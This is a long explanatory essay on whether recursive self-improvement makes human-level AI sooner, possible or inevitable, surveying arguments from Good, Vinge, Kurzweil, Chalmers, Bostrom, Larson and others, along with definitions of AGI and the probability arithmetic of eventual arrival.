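# Is Intelligence Self-Reinforcing, and Does That Make Human-Level AI Inevitable?

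## The difference between sooner, possible and inevitable

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI), also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. People have long asked whether anyone will ever build it and whether anything could stop them. In a well-known argument from 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing intelligent machines is itself intellectual work, so better machines will help to design still better ones. Many people conclude from this that human-level AI will come sooner than steady progress would bring it, and some conclude that it is inevitable. Critics answer that people never do many of the things they could do. Some doubt that human-level AI is possible, and others think it is so far off that its eventual arrival hardly matters.

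A process is self-reinforcing if its output speeds up its own further progress, whether or not this leads to runaway growth. Recursive self-improvement is AI contributing to the research that produces better AI, whether people do nearly all of the work, some of it or none. An intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI progress accelerate sharply. Human-level AI does not require an intelligence explosion. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) observes that machines could overtake people gradually, one ability after another.

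### What counts as human-level

As of December 2026, AI systems do some of the hardest intellectual work, but their abilities are uneven. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, but failed more than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating an ordinary computer.

Some people think AI has already reached human level. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Seven months earlier, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) had answered yes, based on older models.

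Part of the difficulty is that "human level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in schooling, culture and the tools available to them, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues. A usable definition has to specify which people to compare the machine with, and on which abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. It covers ten mental abilities, including reasoning, working memory and vision, drawn from the tests psychologists give to people. It weights them equally and leaves out physical skills. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

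OpenAI's charter, quoted in Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sets an economic standard: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a stricter one. It requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could match a well-educated adult on every psychological test and still fall far short of this second standard.

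The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) grouped the prominent definitions by what they measure, then tested against each group the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychological profiles, ranked levels of capability, and how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under definitions based on replacing workers, because there was too little evidence about jobs. Aguilera Briones did all the sorting and scoring alone, and the individual results are dated because models have improved a great deal since. The disagreement among the definitions is more lasting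 because they measure different things.

Two distinctions remove some of the confusion. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of skill are separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which uses processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results by any means. Only the second matters for the definition at the head of this section, so a machine could meet that definition without thinking as people do.

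Hanna and Bender are harsher. They regard AGI as a vague label whose definitions mostly suit the financial interests of the people who offer them, and they object to executives who present it as inevitable. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) gives this suspicion some support, noting that many of the definitions come from the companies that sell the systems. But claims about AGI can still be meaningful even if the term is vague. A system that passed the Forecasting Research Institute's test, for example, would also count as AGI under most of the other definitions. The vagueness does let people win the argument by choosing the definition. If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI already exists, "never" is false, and "inevitable" is true only in the sense that nobody can now prevent what has happened. Under the broader definition, which requires "roughly the full range" of intellectual work, a system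 with Astra's gaps still falls short, so both claims remain open to dispute.

### A railway to the coast

There are three separate claims about human-level AI: that feedback brings it sooner, that it is possible, and that it is inevitable. People often argue as if the first implied the other two. Suppose a company is building a railway from the middle of a continent towards the coast. The finished track carries rails and sleepers to the workers at its far end, so each mile they lay helps them lay the next. This feedback will bring the line to the coast sooner than mule carts would, if it gets there at all. But it does not show that the line can get there, because there may be a gorge ahead that no bridge can span. Even if there is a passable route, the line's arrival is not inevitable, because the company may go bankrupt or its shareholders may decide that reaching the coast is not worth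 the money.

Feedback is also not necessary for an outcome to be possible or inevitable. The route may be passable for a company that brings up every rail by mule, and a government with enough money and determination to finish the line whatever happened would finish it with mules, only later. The only entailment among the three claims is the trivial one that whatever is inevitable must be possible. Inferring that something is inevitable because it is possible requires further premises about money and motives, and the same is true of AI.

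Speed does make completion more likely in one respect, because a quick project has less time in which to fail. If the company runs a 2% risk each year of stopping for good, a line that takes five years has about a 90% chance of completion (0.98⁵), while one that takes fifty years has about a 36% chance. By the same reasoning, evidence that feedback shortens the time needed to reach human-level AI is also evidence that we are more likely to reach it, though not certain to.

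We can also be confident that something will happen without knowing when. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) points out that the distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. He gives the example of a traveller whose location is hard to predict one hour into her journey, but who will predictably have reached her destination after five. Bad forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are therefore weak evidence that it never will.

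### Kinds of possibility

People use "cannot" for obstacles of very different strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives examples: nobody can be both married and a bachelor, nothing can travel faster than light, nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, and a person cannot leave a palace whose doors are locked.

Something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. The married bachelor is not, because the description contradicts itself. Travel faster than light involves no contradiction, but it is physically impossible because the laws of nature exclude it. *The Epistemology of Modality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a train moving at 150 miles an hour. Such a train was as physically possible in 1700 as it is now, but it was not practically possible, because nobody could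 have built one with the means available. The flight to New York is also practically impossible, because no available aircraft is fast enough. Practical possibility changes over time while physical possibility does not, and a lot of confusion about AI comes from mixing up the two. For example, "no existing method can do this" is a claim about practical possibility, since it concerns the means available now.

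All of these differ from possibility in the sense of "for all anyone knows". Williamson's *Modal Science* classes physical and immediate practical possibility as objective, unlike the kinds that depend on what somebody knows or believes. When people say that human-level AI "may be possible", they often mean only that nobody has ruled it out, which is a weaker claim than that some method would work.

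The most useful kind of possibility for the dispute over AI is technical possibility, which lies between physical and practical possibility. Something is technically possible if the laws of nature allow it and some method, known or not, would achieve it. The second condition is needed because physics might permit an arrangement of matter that no research would ever find.

### Two kinds of inevitability

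Bostrom proposes the technological completion conjecture to get from "possible" to "will happen". The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that neglecting a technology only delays it, because general progress in knowledge and instruments eventually makes it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

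Bostrom himself describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with physical law but so difficult that even endless effort would not produce it, which would make it physically possible but not technically possible in the sense above. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. A lasting ban on one line of research would be an example of this.

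Anyone who accepts the conjecture and thinks human-level AI is technically possible has to regard it as conditionally inevitable, meaning that it is certain to happen if research and development continue. Unconditional inevitability is the much stronger claim that human-level AI will come whatever people choose and whatever happens to them. A war that permanently ended science would refute the unconditional claim but not the conditional one, which applies only if research and development continue.

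The larger claim has defenders. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it from the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has called the merging of human and machine intelligence our "destiny". They contrast this strong position with a weaker one, which they find in Bostrom, that such a transformation is likely if technological trends continue and it proves feasible. They also note that belief in inevitability can help bring AGI about, since companies and states that think it is coming regardless will race to have it first. But an inevitability that depends on competitors' beliefs is conditional, because those beliefs could change.

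### The four answers

| Answer | Asserts | Leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inevitable | Human-level AI is certain to come (in the conditional version, provided that research continues) | When |
| Possible but not inevitable | Some method would reach it, and its arrival is not certain | Whether it comes, and when |
| Never | It will not come at any date | Whether it is impossible or people merely never build it |
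| Not soon, if ever | It will not come within some period | Whether it comes later |

These claims contradict each other less than the heated debate suggests. Unconditional inevitability contradicts both "possible but not inevitable" and "never", but conditional inevitability is compatible with either. For example, someone could believe that continued research would certainly produce human-level AI, but predict that it will never come because they expect governments to end the research permanently.

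A person can say that something will "never" happen and still think it possible, unless their reason is that it cannot exist. Probably nobody will ever build a full-size copy of the Great Pyramid in Belgium, though no principle of engineering forbids it. People who argue about whether AI will "ever" match humans are often disagreeing about two different things, what machines can do and what people will do.

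"Never" entails "not soon", because if human-level AI never arrives, it will not arrive in the next twenty years. But "not soon" does not entail "never". If human-level AI arrives in 2200, someone who said "never" in 2026 will have been wrong, even though "not soon, if ever" was correct. "Not soon" could also be true if human-level AI were inevitable but a long way off. However, a speaker cannot consistently call it inevitable and add "if ever", because "if ever" expresses doubt that it will happen at all.

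"Soon" also needs a date before anyone can test it. In April and May 2026, before Astra's release, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. The median expert put the likelihood at 80%. If it did happen, the median year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. Someone who held exactly these views would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 (a quarter of 80%) and 40% by 2050, with a 20% chance of no such agreement this century. If "soon" means before 2040, that person could truthfully say "probably not soon" while thinking that AGI will probably arrive within the lifetime of children now at school.

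Some sceptics decline to give any of the four answers. The sceptics Fisher and Severini call "strong", such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, hold that long-range predictions of technology are not worth making, or cannot meaningfully be made. This view counts against a confident "never" as much as a confident "inevitable".

### Where the answers part

The timing of human-level AI depends heavily on whether the feedback loop sustains itself. Better AI helps with research, but research may also grow harder as the easy discoveries run out. Fisher and Severini describe this as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. A bottleneck is an input, such as computing power or time for experiments, whose scarcity limits progress even when everything else is plentiful. Progress compounds if innovations outpace bottlenecks and stagnates if they don't. If the loop died out, the case that human-level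 AI will arrive soon would weaken much more than the case that it will arrive eventually, because ordinary research might still get there.

Researchers can measure whether the loop already operates. AI systems now take part in AI research, and the more they contribute, the faster the work should go.

Measurements of the speed of research cannot settle whether people will build human-level AI if they are able to. That depends on cost, rivalry, law and fear, so two people could agree on every such measurement and still disagree about whether human-level AI is inevitable or only possible.

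When a knowledgeable person says "never" or "not soon, if ever" about human-level AI, the value of that statement as evidence depends on what they would need to know to support it. A researcher needs a good grasp of present methods and how fast they improve to know that human-level AI will not come soon, but to know that it will never come, they need grounds for ruling out methods nobody has thought of yet, or for expecting that people will never use them.

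## The case that intelligence builds on itself and will bring human-level AI

### Good and Vinge

Most arguments that human-level AI is bound to come go back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. This "ultraintelligent" machine could therefore design better machines than any person could. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He welcomed the prospect, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

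Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might build such a machine. He thought the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then be mostly a matter of money, and one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only a little more. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. He guessed 1978 as the date for all this. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not.

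Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name in a 1983 magazine column (excerpted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*). "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," he wrote, and history would then reach "a kind of singularity", beyond which nobody could understand the world. Fisher and Severini regard this as the first published claim that such a transition was inevitable. Vinge expected the transition but thought nobody could yet predict how it would come about.

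Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since any one of them would be enough. The first three depended largely on computer hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades, so he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to speed up greatly once it did. People can test ideas in their heads, which lets them adapt thousands of times faster than animals can through natural selection. Machines that tested ideas even faster would speed up everything, including the design of smarter machines.

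Vinge also argued that competition would drive people to keep advancing automation. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, even if every government in the world were terrified of it. He reasoned that each advance brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one merely lets someone else get it first. This part of his case bears most directly on inevitability. It holds only if the advantage is visible and outweighs the drawbacks at every step, and if rivals can't make and enforce an agreement to hold back. It also doesn't show that the Singularity is possible.

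### Kurzweil's succession of S-curves

Good's feedback begins with one extraordinary machine, but Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, finds feedback throughout the history of life and technology. His law is that the more capable methods produced by one stage of evolution help to create the next stage, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. For example, engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, but by the early 2000s, as Kurzweil pointed out, a designer could choose some high-level features and leave twelve levels of intermediate design to a computer.

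Kurzweil accepts the obvious objection that no technology improves exponentially for ever. A new technology improves slowly at first, then explosively, and then levels off as its potential runs out, following a curve like a stretched S. But in the record of calculating devices he sees "a cascade of S-curves", one for each technological paradigm. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, for example, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. In his account, each curve is steeper than the one before, so together they trace continuing exponential growth.

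Kurzweil can therefore accept that some current method, such as today's chips or language models, is near its limit and still expect another to take over. But the law doesn't explain why there must always be another method to find. Better tools explain why people found each successor sooner than they otherwise would have, but they could find it only because it was physically possible. The past successions show that another method has been available each time so far. Whether they justify extending the curve is disputed, and the forecaster Theodore Modis has argued that the whole succession may be part of one larger S-curve.

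### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers wanted to make sceptics say exactly where they disagreed. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, therefore set the argument out in three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person (soon after, absent defeaters).
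3. If there is, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse (soon after, absent defeaters).

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, whether human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, in that people might not want to build AI or might prevent others from building it. Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed with Vinge's point about competition. They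 thought their government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

The qualification "absent defeaters" greatly weakens the word "will" in Chalmers's conclusion. He avoids defining a defeater as whatever prevents superintelligence, since that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. But he assumes that anyone who has a capacity will use it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. So "there will be AI, absent defeaters" comes close to "we will have the ability to build AI". Someone who accepts all three premises can still think that people will decide not to build it.

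Good's reasoning appears only in the third premise. Chalmers bases that premise on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this thesis as the most promising place for an opponent to attack. For example, if a 10% gain in one generation led to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the endless series would add only about 21% to the original level. But this objection would count only against the intelligence explosion, because the first premise, which is about human-level AI, does not depend on the thesis.

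### Growth rates in place of a single machine

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a more quantitative case. They compare the growth of human research effort with the growth of what goes into AI:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| Human research effort worldwide | Less than 5% |
| Computing power used in notable training runs | About 4.5-fold |
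| Efficiency of training methods | About 3-fold |
| Efficiency gains from improvements after initial training | About 3-fold |
| The three AI factors combined | More than 30-fold |

Training is the computation that shapes a model from data. Methods that are three times as efficient need a third of the computation for the same performance. The improvements after initial training include teaching models to use tools and reason at greater length. The figure for computing power comes from estimates since 2010, with a wide margin of error for recent years. The figure for the last of the three factors is an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic.

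MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's, and that this will probably remain true after AI overtakes human abilities. To illustrate the effect, suppose people supply 1,000 units of research a year, growing at 4% a year, and AI supplies one unit, growing 25-fold a year. The total rises by about 6% in the first year, which hardly anyone would notice. It rises by 60% in the second year and nearly tenfold in the third, when AI does more than 90% of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, with faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in fields like drug development, where experiments are slow.

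The example's weak point is that it adds AI research to human research as if one unit could always replace the other. If a system cannot do some essential part of a project, running a thousand copies of it will not finish the project. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore make their claim about AI that can "meaningfully substitute for human research labour". Their trends are a reason to expect such AI to arrive, and a better reason than Good had for his date of 1978. But human researchers and investors produced most of the growth they measured, so it is stronger evidence of fast progress than of feedback.

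### From "possible" to "will happen"

None of this yet shows that people will build what they could build. The technological completion conjecture supplies a premise for that conclusion. Bostrom predicts that if scientific and technological development efforts do "not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He presents this as a bolder version of the expectation that people will obtain most of those capabilities if development continues on a broad front. Under the weaker version, human-level AI could be one of the exceptions.

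On his view, research priorities affect the order in which people develop capabilities, but not which ones they eventually develop. General progress may make a neglected technology easy, or people may reach the same capability through another technology. If governments ended all research on machine learning but left medicine and chip-making alone, neuroscientists might eventually learn to simulate a brain in enough detail to produce human-level AI. Or computers might become so cheap and powerful that a few enthusiasts could do what now takes an enormous data centre.

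The argument from this conjecture to conditional inevitability doesn't depend on feedback, and would work just as well if each discovery slowed the next. The conjecture is also bolder than Chalmers's premises. Chalmers counts active prevention as a defeater, but a ban on AI alone would not trigger Bostrom's proviso, because research in general would continue. Anyone who relies on the conjecture is therefore predicting that every such ban will eventually fail.

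Bostrom does not insist that the conjecture is strictly true, and he allows that someone might accept it but expect development to stop before it is complete. He also points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it. A civilisation that could build human-level AI but chose not to would arguably still fit the conjecture.

### Where the explosion starts

Good's argument starts by assuming a machine that already surpasses people, and everything else follows from what that machine could do. So the argument cannot show that anyone will build the first ultraintelligent machine, or even that building one is possible.

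In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) ask what would happen after people build AGI. Both worked on AGI and expected people to build it, but they set aside the question of whether that would happen. They date the start of the explosion to the day a laboratory can put an AGI with the right skills to work on AGI research. A machine that could do general household work might count as an AGI without being able to improve its own design. In that case there would be "just growth as usual", limited by how fast and how deeply people can think.

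In most of their paper, Loosemore and Goertzel answer a list of possible bottlenecks drawn up by the futurist Anders Sandberg. If software proved too complex to improve, they reply, the AGI could leave it alone and run on faster hardware. If investment were short, governments would provide it for fear of falling behind. Their most interesting reply, on slow experiments, is that laboratories today are short of good scientists, and it would be a strange coincidence if they had also reached the maximum speed at which anyone could run experiments. More and better scientists would presumably find quicker methods. This is a fair argument that experiments are not the tightest limit now, but a much weaker argument that they would not become the limit after a thousandfold increase in thinking, the scale of explosion Loosemore and Goertzel have in mind. They concede that nobody knows where the limits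 on experiments lie.

They offer only a brief opinion, similar to Bostrom's, on whether the first AGI will ever arrive. Progress in neighbouring fields such as neuroscience and computer hardware keeps reducing the effort needed to build AGI, so they find it hard to believe that investors will stay away for ever.

### A loop that includes people

Feedback can bring human-level AI sooner only if it works before human-level AI exists. Chalmers noted that, in principle, a system far less intelligent than a person could start the process if it could make a system better than itself, which could do the same in turn. But he knew of no clear practical example, and thought human beings were the best case of a system able to amplify intelligence.

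The loops that matter at this stage are therefore those in which people use tools to make better tools. Kurzweil's chip designers are part of one. Good described another in 1962, when he wrote that better computers and programming techniques were greatly accelerating work on AI. Vinge called this approach "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a mind from scratch. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

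Vinge also described how such a loop might fail. If single neurons do far more computation than most researchers assumed, the computers of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a human brain. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, with some very powerful computers but no singularity, because people would be unable to automate increasingly complicated hardware design.

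A loop that includes people is also slower than Good's. If tools eliminate half of a researcher's work and leave the other half unchanged, the research goes only twice as fast, however good the tools become. That would still shorten a forty-year project to twenty years, provided the project can succeed. This speedup is enough to support the claim that AI will come sooner, even if no machine can improve itself without help.

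### The bootstrap fallacy

Some AI researchers called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the bootstrap fallacy. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines this objection, which rests mainly on experience. For half a century people had written programs meant to learn and extend themselves, and every one had stopped improving at a disappointing level. The programs that came closest were Douglas Lenat's AM, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko, which could also revise its own rules for searching. Both worked impressively for a while and then stalled.

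Two further arguments support the charge. The first is that no known animal improves itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn a lot, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Individual people settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world as they grow up. The second argument concerns inductive bias, the assumptions a learner needs to generalise from what it has seen. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but restrict what the learner can learn, so it seems that any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in scope.

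Hall replies that evolution should also have stopped advancing at about the stage of single-celled life, but it did not. His best example of a system that keeps improving is the scientific community. Individual scientists forget things, get stuck in their ways and die, but science as a whole has no obvious upper limit, and its discoveries have helped produce further discoveries at an increasing rate. It also avoids the problem of inductive bias, because different scientists have different biases and some of those biases will fit the facts. Hall argues that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines that works like science.

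The example is persuasive because the feedback has actually happened. But science has also grown by recruiting more scientists, which is different from one learner becoming steadily more capable. AI could also grow in numbers, since people can copy a trained system as often as their hardware allows. Hall concluded that self-improvement without limit is possible but would take a whole community of AI systems at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than Vinge feared. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming turned out to be one of the first professional skills AI acquired.

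Hall also argues that human-level AI could arrive even if unlimited self-improvement is a fallacy. People often conflate the two ideas, but humans might be able to build a machine as intelligent as themselves even if neither they nor the machine could keep improving indefinitely.

### Reasons that do not depend on feedback

Hall's reply, like Good's argument, takes the first human-level machine for granted. Chalmers gives two separate reasons for expecting one. The first is brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behaviour. Chalmers argues that the brain appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey natural laws, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. Some philosophers object that an emulation might lack real understanding or consciousness.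 Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour, which is reasonable when the issue is whether a machine could do people's intellectual work. A more serious objection is that some non-physical process might help control the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

His second reason is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce something comparable much faster.

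The evolutionary argument is the weaker of the two, and Chalmers gave it a secondary role when he replied to 26 commentaries on his paper. The history of evolution is vastly more complex than a brain, and intelligence might have depended on more of that complexity than we could reproduce. Carl Shulman and Bostrom also raised the problem of a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion billion, anyone who wonders about it must live on such a planet, so our existence is little evidence of how hard it was to produce us. Chalmers agreed that the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses is some evidence that intelligence is not so hard to evolve.

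That leaves emulation as his main argument. He allowed about a century to simulate individual cells and their connections well, another for whatever else matters inside the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were guesses, but they show that the argument depends little on feedback, since it would hold even if research never accelerated. Emulation supports human-level AI much better than it supports an intelligence explosion, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

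## The case that human-level AI is possible but not inevitable

Even if Chalmers is right that the brain is a machine and that people could build another as capable, that does not mean they will. Writers who call human-level AI possible but not inevitable usually think either that researchers may fail to build it or that people may choose not to, and evidence for one of these claims has little bearing on the other.

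### A path that nobody may find

Erik Larson, who trained as a philosopher and a programmer, wrote in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that "the myth of artificial intelligence is that its arrival is inevitable". He did not think human-level AI was impossible, but he rejected the belief that research was already on a path towards it, which he thought existed "only in our imaginations".

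The mathematician William Dembski, who reviewed Larson's book admiringly in Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence*, explains the argument with the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp post because that is where the light is. Researchers had built champion programs for chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* because their methods suited those narrow problems. In Larson's view, this did not show whether the methods could produce general intelligence, and a method that could might not exist.

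Larson's main example of something nobody knew how to program was abduction, which means guessing the explanation that best fits the facts. Deduction applies a rule to a case: all men are mortal, so this man is mortal. Induction generalises from cases. The Critic's *The limits of logic* gives the example of someone who has only met squirrels smaller than himself and concludes that all squirrels are. Abduction is what a mechanic does when she hears a rattle and suspects a loose exhaust pipe. The number of conceivable explanations is practically unlimited, but people somehow think of the few that are relevant. Larson argued that no combination of deduction and induction could reproduce this ability.

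He made a similar argument about language. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", any English speaker knows that "it" means the trophy. Dembski reported that machines did no better than chance on such sentences. That claim was already out of date in 2021, and today's language models handle such sentences routinely.

Recent progress has also weakened the argument about abduction. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote in a comment on the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI agents can now discover and exploit real-world software vulnerabilities. To do this, an agent has to guess how a program might fail and then test the guess, which looks very much like abduction. Researchers built these agents without the theory of abduction that Larson thought they lacked.

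His more general point is harder to dismiss. Nobody has a complete theory of what general intelligence requires, so nobody can prove that present methods will supply it. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in early 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, cites this result to challenge the companies' confidence. But the researchers were judging the methods of early 2025, before most of the recent progress, and their answers don't show whether some other method would work.

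A method can also go unused for years after it becomes practical. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in the Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) that the computing power needed to train GPT-2, an early language model, existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it. Nobody knew it was worth doing, although someone did eventually try.

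### Curves that flatten

Researchers could also be on the right path but stop making progress before they reach human-level AI. Kurzweil's answer was his succession of S-curves, in which a new technology takes over as each old one levels off. Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. According to Fisher and Severini, Modis holds that anything subject to competition eventually meets natural limits, so Kurzweil's apparently exponential curve may be only the middle of a single large S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

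The dispute is difficult to settle because an exponential and an S-curve look alike until the S-curve nears its ceiling. On the standard S-curve, called the logistic, the growth rate is r(1 − x/K), where x is the present level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. Growth is only 0.1% slower than on a pure exponential if the ceiling is a thousand times the present level, and 10% slower if it is ten times. In the second case, a technology that would otherwise improve by 40% a year improves by 36%, a difference few measurements of technology are precise enough to detect.

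Both sides have made bad extrapolations. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72% of people, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. He presented the figure as a rough illustration, but it was too low even though he was working with a percentage, which has a known maximum. The American historian Henry Adams made the opposite mistake. In the 1900s he extended the doubling of coal production into a general law of acceleration and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

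Even if Modis is right about the shape of the curve, the level at which it flattens matters more for human-level AI. If it flattened at twice human ability, Kurzweil would be wrong about endless acceleration, but people would already have built human-level AI. To show that human-level AI may never arrive, a sceptic needs a reason to expect the curve to flatten below human ability, and its shape doesn't provide one.

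### What a confident believer has to know

Fisher and Severini class Modis as a "weak" sceptic because he accepts long-range forecasting and disputes only the forecast. "Strong" sceptics such as Boden reject long-range forecasting itself. Fisher and Severini place the economist Daron Acemoglu close to Boden because he limited his estimates of AI's economic effects to ten years. The labels are slightly confusing because a strong believer is more certain about what will happen, while a strong sceptic is more certain that nobody can know.

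Fisher and Severini argue that everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions, none of which science can settle:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognise it if it did?
- How far ahead can anyone usefully forecast technology?
- Will technological progress accelerate, continue at a steady rate or stagnate?

They conclude that someone who says AGI is on the horizon needs a favourable answer to all three, and someone who calls it inevitable needs to be certain of all three. A person who is 90% confident of each answer, and treats them as independent, should be only about 73% confident of all three (0.9³).

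But Fisher and Severini set a heavier burden than a claim about eventual arrival needs. They require exponential progress, whereas steady progress would also reach human level if it continued long enough and met no ceiling. Their demand about recognition is also easier to meet if human-level AI means doing people's intellectual work, which people can observe. Their argument is strongest against the claim that AGI is both certain and close.

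### The arithmetic of "eventually"

Many people find it obvious that anything possible will happen given enough time. Whether it will depends on how the yearly chance of arrival changes. Let h be the probability that human-level AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The chance that it fails to arrive that year is 1 − h, and the chance that it never arrives is the product of these factors over all future years. So:

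chance of arrival ever = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

If no single year is certain to bring human-level AI, the probability that it eventually arrives is 1 exactly when the yearly chances add up to infinity. If the chance in a given year is h, the chance of no arrival that year is 1 − h, which is never greater than e^(−h). The chance of no arrival at all is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the yearly chances. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of no arrival shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, the chances after some year add up to less than 1. The probability of arrival after that year is then also less than 1, so there is some chance that human-level AI never arrives.

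| Yearly chance of arrival | Within 50 years | Ever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% every year | About 92% | Certain |
| 5%, then half as much each year | About 10% | About 10% |
| 5% divided by the number of the year (5%, 2.5%, 1.7%…) | About 20% | Certain |

All three cases start with the same 5% chance, and human-level AI is possible in every year of each. In the second case, it will still probably never arrive. In the third, it is certain to arrive eventually, but the chance that it arrives within a million years is only about 51%.

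Bostrom's completion conjecture amounts to a claim that, while research continues, the yearly chance of developing any important, technically possible capability does not dwindle as it does in the second case. His reason, that general progress makes even neglected technologies easier to develop, is a good one. But the chance could still dwindle if researchers exhausted promising ideas faster than new ones appeared, or if governments became steadily better at enforcing a ban.

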